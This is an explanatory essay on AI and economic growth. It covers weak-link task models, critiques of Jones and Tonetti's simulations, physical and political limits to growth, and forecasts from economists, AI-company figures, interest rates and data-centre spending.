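Economists use the term "weak link" for an essential task that improves slowly. Charles Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, a common step in scientific calculations. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, and a faster computer doesn't help with that decision.

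### The weak-link formula

Suppose the work in an economy falls into two groups of tasks. X is the output of the tasks that AI takes over, and Z is the output of the rest. Both start at 1, and so does total output. If s is the share of costs that goes to the tasks AI takes over, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then

outputᵖ = s × Xᵖ + (1 − s) × Zᵖ, where p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

At an elasticity of one half, p is −1, and the formula becomes

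1 ÷ output = s ÷ X + (1 − s) ÷ Z

This works like travel time. If nine hours of a ten-hour journey are by train, an infinitely fast train cuts the journey to one hour and makes the traveller ten times as fast. Similarly, if AI makes X unlimited, s ÷ X falls to zero and output rises to 1 ÷ (1 − s). At other elasticities (σ) below one, output rises to that value raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ).

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output multiplies by (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
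|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The labels for software and cognitive work come from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, so at an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would make the country only 2 per cent richer. They assume that cognitive work accounts for half of all pay, or about a third of GDP.

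These are level effects, but a large one can mean very fast growth while it lasts. If the tenfold gain took ten years, the economy would grow by about 26 per cent a year (1.26¹⁰ ≈ 10) and take less than two years to grow by half, even though AI had not automated a tenth of the work. If the same gain took fifty years, growth would be 4.7 per cent a year. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its extent. Charles Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

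The formula also assumes that everyone stays in their old job. If AI takes over half of the work, the people and equipment it frees could move to the other half and double output there. At an elasticity of one half, total output would then rise fourfold instead of twofold. If AI takes over nine tenths of the work, output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. These are upper limits, because a truck driver can't become a surgeon in a year. But the formula underestimates the gain wherever people can retrain.

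Human tasks already limit how much AI increases software output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. Before a team can release a program, someone has to decide what it should do, review the code and test it.

The formula can be used to estimate how much this other work matters. If coding output rises 2.8-fold and releases rise 1.3-fold, then at an elasticity of one half, coding accounts for about 36 per cent of the cost of a release. Even unlimited coding output would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. The estimate is crude because the extra code may be less valuable than the old code, and developers may take time to turn it into finished products. AI may also take over reviewing and testing, and some other task would then limit releases.

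### How much past growth came from automation?

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how weak links shaped growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023. In their model, firms hand a task to machines once machines become the cheaper way of doing it. At that moment the two methods cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. This gives the equation

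TFP growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × extra improvement of machines

General improvement covers people getting better at their tasks, along with any other source of productivity growth. With their estimates, in per cent a year, the equation is

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

These numbers depend on how quickly firms automated tasks in the past, which no official statistic records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed about 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far firms had automated each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67 to 19 per cent, or by about 1.7 per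 cent a year.

As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on fewer of them and become more productive. At an elasticity of 0.3, each 1 per cent fall in the human share of tasks raises labour's productivity by about 1.43 per cent (1 ÷ 0.7), so automation at 1.7 per cent a year adds about 2.4 percentage points to its yearly growth. Labour's productivity in the model grew by only 2.3 per cent a year, so the remainder attributed to general improvement is −0.1 points.

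The finding that people have hardly improved since 1950 excludes gains from education, which are counted separately in the official data. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a graduate without a computer writes essays or inverts matrices much better today than in 1950.

They next calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87 per cent. Better machines would have made the same third of tasks ever cheaper, until those tasks made up very little of total costs. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 per cent.

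The 87 per cent figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on the use of ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method no longer shows that automation mattered much. The loss also varies with the elasticity, from 57 per cent at 0.1 to 134 per cent at 0.5, where productivity would have fallen.

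The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if firms couldn't use them for new tasks. That is unlikely, because firms would have had less reason to develop them. But the general idea is convincing, because a better loom helps only with weaving. Growth continued because firms kept finding new work for machines.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the simulation with two rates of machine improvement.

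| | AI continues past automation | Whole economy improves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Singularity | not for at least 75 years | around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if AI continues the automation of the past, income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be at constant growth, a gain equal to about six years of growth at 2 per cent. For 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do every task or never manage the last 3 per cent. After that, if some tasks always need people, growth falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve in the model. Jones and Tonetti chose that rate by judgement.

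The computer-industry simulation will be much easier to check. In the simulation, growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year and passes 6 per cent by 2030. US real GDP grew by 2.3 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the economy is not yet on that path.

Whether growth settles down or explodes in the model depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When a shrinking but never empty set of tasks needs people and Φ is below one, growth eventually settles at

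long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

They estimate Φ at 0.95 if AI continues the past trend of automation, and assume population growth of 1 per cent. Long-run growth is then 19 per cent a year, although the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. With Φ at 0.90, it would be 9 per cent. For the computer industry, Φ is 2.06, so growth explodes. The distant future in these simulations therefore depends on differences in Φ too small for anyone to measure, while the slow start is much less sensitive to them.

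### How the results changed between drafts

The figures above come from the 29 March 2026 version. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, used a higher elasticity and did not include a computer-industry simulation.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| TFP growth lost without new automation since 1950 | 134% | 87% |
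| Output above trend in 2060, if AI continues past automation | 19% | 13% |
| Earliest singularity | after about 178 years | around 2060 |

Balsinde reported in *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a February talk by two speakers, that explosive growth might be delayed by 75 years. Within two months, the speakers' fastest simulation showed it arriving in less than 40 years. Most of that change came from adding a scenario with faster improvement, and little from new evidence about AI.

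A later draft of the paper uses an elasticity of 0.2, and growth in its fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (July 2026). Charles Jones had already shown 13.0 per cent for 2040 on the equivalent chart in May, up from 9.6 per cent in March. If AI continues the automation of the past, growth still starts at 2.0 per cent, and the later rates marked on the chart rose by only 0.1 percentage points each. Slow growth over the next few decades has therefore been a stable result for that scenario, but the date of a possible growth explosion has changed.

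### Does the past pace of automation still apply?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model for studying past growth but doubts that its structure suits AI. He was responding to the earlier draft, though most of his objections also apply to the March version.

In the model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks at once. Coey objects that companies would concentrate on the tasks that hold up the rest of the economy, because those tasks become expensive and anyone who automates one can make a lot of money. These weak links might then disappear faster than in the simulations. This is probably Coey's strongest point, although high rewards don't guarantee success. Hospitals and schools have been expensive for decades and still rely mostly on people.

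Coey also notes that the model treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. He suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that companies can build up by investing in AI. The model also does not allow machines and people to do a task together, although many people use AI this way. A nurse with a good diagnostic assistant may treat more patients even if no machine can replace her.

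His broadest criticism is that decades of past data can't capture what researchers have learned about AI in the last few years. The computer-industry simulation partly addresses this by letting machines improve more than twice as fast, but it is still based on the history of an older technology that didn't learn to do new tasks by itself.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the pace. At an elasticity of 0.3, and with enough new machines to keep capital's share of income constant, growth in output per worker depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks still left to people:

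| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth in output per worker | Years for human tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2.5% | 40 |
| 4.2% (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 6.3% | 16 |
| 10% | 16% | 7 |
| 17% | 30% | 4 |

Growth can thus reach 30 per cent a year despite weak links if automation is ten times as fast as in the past. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise found that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks. This also holds in Jones and Tonetti's model, so the two papers differ more on the likely pace of automation than on the theory.

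Such growth could last only for a limited time if some tasks always required people. If machines took over tasks until people did 5 per cent of them instead of 19, output per worker would rise about sevenfold before growth faded, or about fourteenfold if the human share fell to 3 per cent. At the past pace of automation, that share would take almost 80 years to fall to 5 per cent, but it would take only about seven years if it fell by 17 per cent a year.

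The blogger Bayesian Investor expects the faster pace, with growth reaching at least 30 per cent by 2040. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at every task that growth requires. The elasticity would then hardly matter, because human work would no longer be one of the weak links.

That reasoning is sound if machines can do every necessary task, but the date is much less convincing. The date depends on recent progress in cognitive tests carrying over to physical work, and on robot hardware becoming an ordinary engineering problem. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring an old house as an example of work that people may keep doing for decades. Automating it requires a robot that can get into the walls as well as software that understands the wiring.

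### Evidence for an elasticity below one

The elasticity between tasks is hard to observe directly, so economists more often estimate how easily capital can replace labour in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of past studies that found an average elasticity of 0.3, a 2021 study that found 0.5 to 0.7, and a 2025 study that found 0.4 to 0.5. These figures should be upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms facing higher wages can also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

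Computers provide more direct evidence. Their share of business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent despite enormous growth in computing power. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough of it to raise its share. Agriculture has followed the same pattern over a longer period. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, notes that it has shrunk from about half of US output to a couple of per cent, although in 2018 one farmer with a combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours.

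The evidence that tasks are essential to one another is therefore fairly good, but it does not show that people are essential. Jones and Tonetti assume that a machine that can do a task is a perfect substitute for a person in that task, so weak links appear in their model only because some tasks still need people. An elasticity of 0.3 measures how much a shortage of electricians would slow construction, whether the electricians are people or robots. If machines could do every task, builders could fix that shortage by ordering more robots.

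Evidence from computers helps little on that point, because no computer of the last fifty years could do every task. Radiology shows the risk of assuming too early that one can. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones notes that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because they do much more than read scans.

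One sign of change would be a lasting rise in computers' share of income while computing kept getting cheaper. Spending on computers is growing very fast, but chip prices are rising too, so the AI boom is not yet a clear test.

### Energy, land and materials

Even in an economy without human workers, an essential input that machines couldn't produce more of would limit output. Suppose energy makes up 5 per cent of costs and its supply never grows. Even if every other input were unlimited, output could rise at most 20-fold if the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs were 0.5, and 3.6-fold if it were 0.3. These limits are tight, but robots could raise them by building more power stations.

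How many it could build depends partly on physics. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, it would match that in 33 years. At 2 per cent a year, it would take about 440.

Heat would become a problem sooner, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. After 16 years of growth at 30 per cent, energy use would equal 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight. That would warm the planet by very roughly a degree, unless the energy came from sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. If energy use grows with output, these limits rule out a century of 30 per cent growth on Earth, but not a decade of it. Better efficiency would postpone them. For the first decade, the time needed to build power stations and grids matters more. Binder estimates that even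 with very high investment, the first doubling of US energy output would take 4.3 years.

Land is different because its supply is almost fixed. If land accounts for 5 per cent of costs and its elasticity with other inputs is one, doubling everything except land raises output by 93 per cent, so growth would slow only gradually. At a lower elasticity, land would take a growing share of income and eventually limit output much more. Taller buildings and factories in deserts would help, but farms and seaside houses would become extremely expensive. Materials are an intermediate case because mining companies can dig up more ore, at a rising cost, and recyclers can reuse existing materials.

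### Waiting for experiments

Research can also run into limits that more intelligence doesn't remove. Many theories fit any given set of facts, so scientists keep needing new observations. Benjamin Jones points out that if an AI needed a particle accelerator bigger than the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to choose between its theories, it would have to wait years for someone to build one.

How much slow experiments limit growth depends on whether they can run at the same time. Suppose testing a new drug takes eight years. If AI designed a thousand drugs at once, the first results would still take eight years, but companies could test all thousand at the same time and start testing another thousand the next year. The delay would postpone the benefits without reducing the number of new drugs.

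Slow experiments delay progress more when each one depends on the last. If every round takes two years, technology can improve by 30 per cent a year only if each round improves it by 69 per cent (1.3² = 1.69). Simulations might replace some experiments, and AI could choose the others better. But research in fields such as ageing, where outcomes take decades to appear, will probably remain slow.

### Replacing equipment at 30 per cent growth

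In his review of Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, Benjamin Jones considers 30 per cent growth very unlikely. He objects to the claim that a tenfold rise in the growth rate has a precedent. Growth began close to zero, so the ratio can be almost anything, while the actual increase was only about 3 percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 per cent growth in the same way. Both points are right, which is a reason not to rely much on the ratio.

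The review's more practical objection concerns equipment. At 30 per cent growth, income per person would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, which Jones argues would require entirely new kinds of machines and infrastructure. The move from horses to aeroplanes needed airports, suppliers and trained crews, and it made stables and coach drivers redundant. An economy growing at 30 per cent would have to go through a bigger change in much less time.

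Obsolescence could slow growth even if machines did all the work. Under the formula for such an economy, growth is 45 per cent a year if each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output a year, half of output is invested and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year (0.50 × 1 − 0.05). If owners also had to scrap a fifth of their equipment each year because it was out of date, growth would fall to 25 per cent (0.50 × 1 − 0.25).

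Replacing old equipment would be less of a burden if growth came mainly from building more machines of the same kind than if it came from rapid invention. The original equipment could keep running, and it would soon be a small part of the total. A capital stock that grows by 30 per cent a year is 3.7 times as large after five years, so the original equipment would then make up at most 27 per cent of it.

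More machines don't always help, however. More self-driving cars would not get anyone across town faster and might cause more traffic jams. Jones concludes that some services would need new inventions, such as a much faster way to travel.

Davidson replied that output could rise a great deal without new infrastructure. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would be a 100-fold increase, or about 18 years of 30 per cent growth. But wealthy people spend much of their money on large houses, travel and staff, so giving everyone the same would take an enormous amount of construction. His other example, unlimited expert advice on medicine, law or business, is more persuasive because AI could supply it through existing computers. But such advice would soon become cheap and make up a smaller share of GDP.

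### Law, politics and the wish for human service

People who would lose from a new technology might persuade governments to block it, as pilots and airlines might if an invention made aeroplanes worthless. Benjamin Jones thinks such resistance would be much stronger at 30 per cent growth, since governments already struggle with job losses at 2 per cent. AI would also not automatically fix the bad government that keeps existing technology out of use in many countries. Such government is part of the reason most people live where consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than in the richest countries, or even 100 times lower.

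A law's effect depends on what it requires. If it reserved a tenth of the economy for human workers, and the elasticity of substitution were one half, output could rise at most tenfold before workers moved into the reserved jobs. A rule that a doctor must approve each diagnosis would be much less restrictive, because one doctor could approve hundreds a day while AI did most of the work. Davidson expected such arrangements, and thought places with looser rules would prosper and others would copy them. That may be true of business software, but governments have kept strict rules on medicines and nuclear power for decades despite the cost.

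Customers can also insist on human service. People may want a human teacher for their children, or prefer to watch human athletes, even if machines do better. Suppose they spend a tenth of their money on such services, whose supply never grows, while the supply of everything else grows by 30 per cent a year. At an elasticity of one half, the economy develops as follows:

| After | Size of economy | Growth over the next year | Share of spending on human services |
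|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1 | 26% | 10% |
| 5 years | 2.9 | 20% | 29% |
| 10 years | 6.1 | 10% | 61% |
| 20 years | 9.5 | 1% | 95% |

Growth slows because human services become so expensive relative to everything else that they take up most spending. But these services could expand at first, as people who lost other jobs became carers, teachers or musicians. If nine tenths of workers moved into them, their supply could rise up to tenfold, and growth would stay high for longer. People's preferences might also change once a human tutor cost a hundred times as much as an equally good machine.

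## What do forecasters and markets expect, and why do they disagree?

Economists mostly expect AI to speed up US growth only a little, even when they assume it will outperform people at most tasks. Several well-known people at AI companies expect growth of 10 per cent a year or more. Bond prices fit the economists' view better, but technology companies are spending so much that their investment will pay off only if AI becomes far more productive.

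### A survey of five groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago between October 2025 and February 2026.

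Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or even days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

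On average, economists put the probability of rapid progress at 14 per cent, moderate progress at 47 per cent and slow progress at 39 per cent. Their median for rapid progress was 10 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 7 to 20 per cent.

The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth. "AI experts" combines the industry and policy groups.

| | Overall forecast, 2025–29 | Overall forecast, 2045–49 | With rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress, 2045–49 |
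|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The paper's abstract gives growth with rapid AI progress as "around 4%", a rounded figure for the expert groups. The economists' median for 2045–49 is 3.5 per cent. Little can be learned about the effects of such powerful AI from their 3.3 per cent forecast for 2025–29, because that period ends a year before AI has to reach the level described.

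At 3.5 per cent a year the economy grows by half in about 12 years, compared with 16 years at 2.5 per cent. But the median economist was very unsure, giving a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2045–49 would be below 1 per cent with rapid progress, and the same chance that it would be above 7 per cent. At those rates, the economy would take 41 years or 6 years to grow by half. The corresponding range for AI experts was 2.3 to 9.3 per cent growth a year.

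These GDP forecasts also allow for a smaller workforce. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect the share of adults who work or want to work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. They expect labour productivity to grow by 4.0 per cent a year, faster than in the post-war boom.

Economists most often mentioned slow adoption when asked why such capable AI would not raise growth further. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect it to assist with 24 per cent of the hours people work in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050. That is very slow adoption for a technology assumed to be able to do most tasks as cheaply as a person by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists other reasons, including an ageing population, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants. Several economists also noted that no developed economy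 has sustained double-digit growth.

The survey has weaknesses. Only 3 per cent of the experts invited completed it, which took about eight hours, and only two of the 69 economists were among the famous ones the researchers had hoped to include. Respondents also saw charts of past growth while they answered, which may have drawn their forecasts towards past rates.

### Forecasts from people at AI companies

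*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several much higher forecasts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said AI could raise growth to roughly 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond." Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as a doubling every year, but he could also have meant two doublings in the decade, or about 15 per cent growth a year.

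Elon Musk guessed in September 2026 that AI will roughly double US GDP growth to 4 per cent in 2027, according to the Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) quotes his bolder forecast from May that the economy will probably be twice its current size in five or six years. If growth is only 4 per cent in 2027, output would have to grow about 15 per cent a year from 2028 to double by mid-2032.

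Anthropic's published scenarios are more cautious than its chief executive's predictions. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), growth is 2.4 per cent a year in the "modest" scenario, 5.4 in the "substantial" one and 15.4 in the "extreme" one, which also has 12 per cent unemployment. Growth in the extreme scenario is nearly twice as fast as in China's rise, to which the article likens it. China's output per person grew about tenfold in the 30 years to 2020, or 8 per cent a year.

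Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, also predicts double-digit growth. She bases this on the amount of text and other data that AI models process, which rose 25-fold in one year. Huxiu's *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026) objects that heavier use of AI is not the same as more output, just as mobile data traffic once soared without a matching rise in GDP. Huxiu also reports that ARK assumes productivity growth of 5 to 7 per cent and workforce growth of about 1 per cent, which add up to GDP growth of 6 to 8 per cent, less than Wood predicts.

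People at AI companies know the technology well, but they also profit when investors expect a lot from it. Moll and Imas also suspect that people whose own work AI has transformed may make the honest mistake of assuming that the rest of the economy is changing as quickly. Forecasts of 10 per cent growth or more are also unusual among the AI experts in the survey, whose median forecast was 5.3 per cent even assuming rapid AI progress.

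### The case against double-digit growth by 2040

Moll and Imas expect AI to keep improving very quickly but think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline, about double the recent rate. They stress that theory allows much faster growth and that their argument is about timing.

They recommend thinking about income levels before growth rates. For Americans to be twice as rich in 15 years, growth would have to be only 4.7 per cent a year, while growth of 16.6 per cent would make them ten times as rich. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it isn't strong evidence against fast growth. Few people in China in 1990 would have expected to be three times as rich 15 years later, yet growth of 8 per cent a year produces roughly that increase.

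Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold together:

- AI takes over work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI do not destroy much of the gain.
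- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 17 per cent. The true chance could be higher, because AI good enough to automate research would probably spread quickly to other work. The last condition may not be necessary, because growth could pass 10 per cent without faster research if machines did all production and owners invested half of output. But that would still require rapid automation and enormous investment, which are the conditions most in doubt before 2040.

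Moll and Imas have bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. This is a weaker claim than the one they argue for, since they would win the bet even if growth reached 12 per cent.

### What interest rates reveal about expected growth

Investors have money at stake, so market prices may reveal expectations that surveys miss. People who expect to be richer save less and borrow more, which should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates before growth itself rises. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI and argued that fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because people have little reason to save if they may not live to use the money.

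A common version of the theory is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

Here θ measures how much people dislike having far more to spend in some years than in others. Suppose θ is one, impatience is 1 per cent, and investors are sure that growth will be 2 per cent for ten years and then 10 per cent for twenty. Real rates would be 3 per cent at first and 11 per cent later, so a 30-year loan would pay about 8.3 per cent a year above inflation. In May 2026 the US government was paying only 2.7 per cent above inflation to borrow for 30 years.

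Bond investors were clearly not confident of 10 per cent growth in the 2030s. Stanford's tracker showed nothing unusual in the ten-year real rate in June. Investors may still have thought such growth possible, since a one-in-ten chance of it would add only about half a percentage point to the 30-year rate.

Bond yields had risen by September, and much of the rise seemed to be in real rates, the brokerage Dolat Capital told The Tribune. This could mean investors expect faster growth, but Dolat Capital points to heavy government borrowing, spending on defence and infrastructure, and higher interest rates in Japan. The US government also has about $8 trillion of debt to refinance. AI companies are borrowing heavily too, which can push up rates even if lenders expect no lasting change in growth.

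Interest rates might also stay low if AI raises productivity in occasional large jumps. In Wachter and Wachter's model, each year after 2030 has about a 4 per cent chance of such a jump. The jumps add a lot to average growth, but cautious people keep saving because most years won't have one. With moderate caution, and with AI eventually making up nearly the whole economy, safe interest rates rise by only half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points.

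Share prices imply a more optimistic outlook than bond prices do, at least on Wachter and Wachter's calculation. Companies in the S&P 500 index paid dividends worth 1.06 per cent of their share prices in May 2026. If investors require a return of about 8 per cent after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 per cent a year. But the required return is an assumption that includes 5 percentage points for the risk of holding shares. With 3 points instead, the implied growth falls below 5 per cent. Companies also return cash by buying back shares, and counting buybacks would lower the implied growth further.

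### What data-centre spending implies

Wachter and Wachter also use investment to estimate how much growth technology companies must be expecting. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies plan to invest about $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that they will invest $1,090 billion in 2027.

By the same estimates, the companies had about $620 billion of equipment and buildings before the boom. Four years of this investment would replace what wears out and make that stock about 2.7 times as large. In the model, firms want 2.7 times as much capital only if AI has become 2.7 times as productive. The AI sector starts at about 3 per cent of the economy, so total output rises by about 5 per cent (0.03 × 1.7).

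The model then allows up to two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 per cent chance.

| Scenario | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Average extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate: no more jumps | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative: one more | 50% | 20% | 2.6 points |
| "Singularity": two more | 25% | 58% | 6.8 points |

The middle figures are total gains over seven years, and the last column converts them to compound annual rates. In the "singularity" scenario, AI alone would let the economy grow by half in less than seven years, but output would remain finite despite the name.

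The probabilities in the table are not forecasts. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 per cent to represent maximum uncertainty, and nothing in the investment data shows that either jump will happen. Their estimate of the initial jump has better support, but it measures what managers believe. Managers could be wrong, as telecoms companies were when they laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do.

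Still, the lowest scenario is far above Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7 per cent productivity gain over ten years. Unless AI does much more than he expected, these companies will lose a lot of money.

### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

The 14 published projections in Cunningham's compilation range from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. Twelve are 2.8 points or lower, and the other two are 18 and 30. The two highest figures come from models in which AI automates all work within a few decades. The 18-point figure is Korinek and Suh's estimate for full automation within 20 years.

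The 30-point figure comes from GATE, the Epoch AI simulation, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

Most of the low projections are for AI with roughly the capabilities it had in 2023. Goldman Sachs, for example, left out robots and outdoor work. Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, argues that the dispute is mainly "about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, economists and technologists would make similar forecasts if they agreed on how quickly AI would improve.

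Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what AI would do to the economy. In the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, disagreement about the likelihood of rapid AI progress explained only 0.3 per cent of the total variation, while disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress explained 16 per cent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

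That is true of these economists, but partly because they expect AI progress to add so little to growth. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7 per cent chance and another gives it 20 per cent. If both think rapid progress would add one point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If both think it would add 27 points, bringing growth to 30 per cent, their forecasts differ by 3.5 points.

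The survey's top category also covers a wide range of AI, from systems that barely meet its description in 2030 to systems that far exceed it. Two people who both assumed rapid progress may have pictured very different AI, and the resulting gap between their growth forecasts would look like a disagreement about economics. Still, the forecasts show that people can expect very capable AI without expecting fast growth.

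### How moderate differences multiply

A growth forecast depends on how much work AI can do, how much of that work firms give to it, how easily output from automated tasks can substitute for output from tasks people still do, and how much of the gain shows up in GDP. The weak-link formula can combine these four factors.

A cautious forecaster might expect that in ten years AI will be able to do 40 per cent of work, and that firms will use it for 30 per cent of that. AI then makes 12 per cent of all work practically free (0.40 × 0.30). With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, output rises by 5.6 per cent, because (1 ÷ 0.88)^(0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 1.056. If four fifths of this shows up in GDP, measured output rises by 4.5 per cent over the decade, which adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

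The table replaces the cautious answers with optimistic ones. All the values are illustrative.

| Question | Cautious | Optimistic | Extra growth a year if only this changes | Extra growth if this and the rows above change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much work can AI do? | 40% | 90% | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| For how much of that do firms use it? | 30% | 90% | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| How easily can other tasks replace scarce ones? | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
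| How much of the gain does GDP record? | 80% | 100% | 0.5 | 18.1 |

If the four answers in the cautious forecast are changed one at a time, the separate gains add up to about 2.5 percentage points. Changing all four together adds almost 18 points, because AI has a large effect only if it can do many tasks and firms use it widely. Two people can therefore disagree only moderately on each question and still forecast 0.4 and 18 per cent.

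The calculation leaves out extra investment and faster research, which would raise the higher figures most. It also assumes people stay in their old jobs.

The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues that AI will do little for care, construction or hospitality, and that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, about a fifth of the economy, would raise total output by "only 20 percent". With an elasticity of one half, the gain would be 11 per cent. Spread over ten years, that smaller gain would still add about 1 percentage point a year to growth, and the full 20 per cent would add 1.8 points, more than most of the projections in Cunningham's compilation.

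The Bennett School of Public Policy also asks how much people would value what AI helps produce. Most studies estimate how much more people could produce with AI, but few examine what they would want the extra output for. If people have little use for more legal documents or software, making these almost free will not add much to GDP. New medicines or cheaper housing would be worth far more, so forecasters need to consider which products AI improves as well as how many tasks it can do.

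### How did earlier forecasts turn out?

People have often had good reasons to expect technology to speed up growth. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s. Universities were expanding, travel was getting faster and cheaper, and engineers were using computers to design better computers. A forecast that growth would double might have seemed reasonable, but US growth slumped after 1970.

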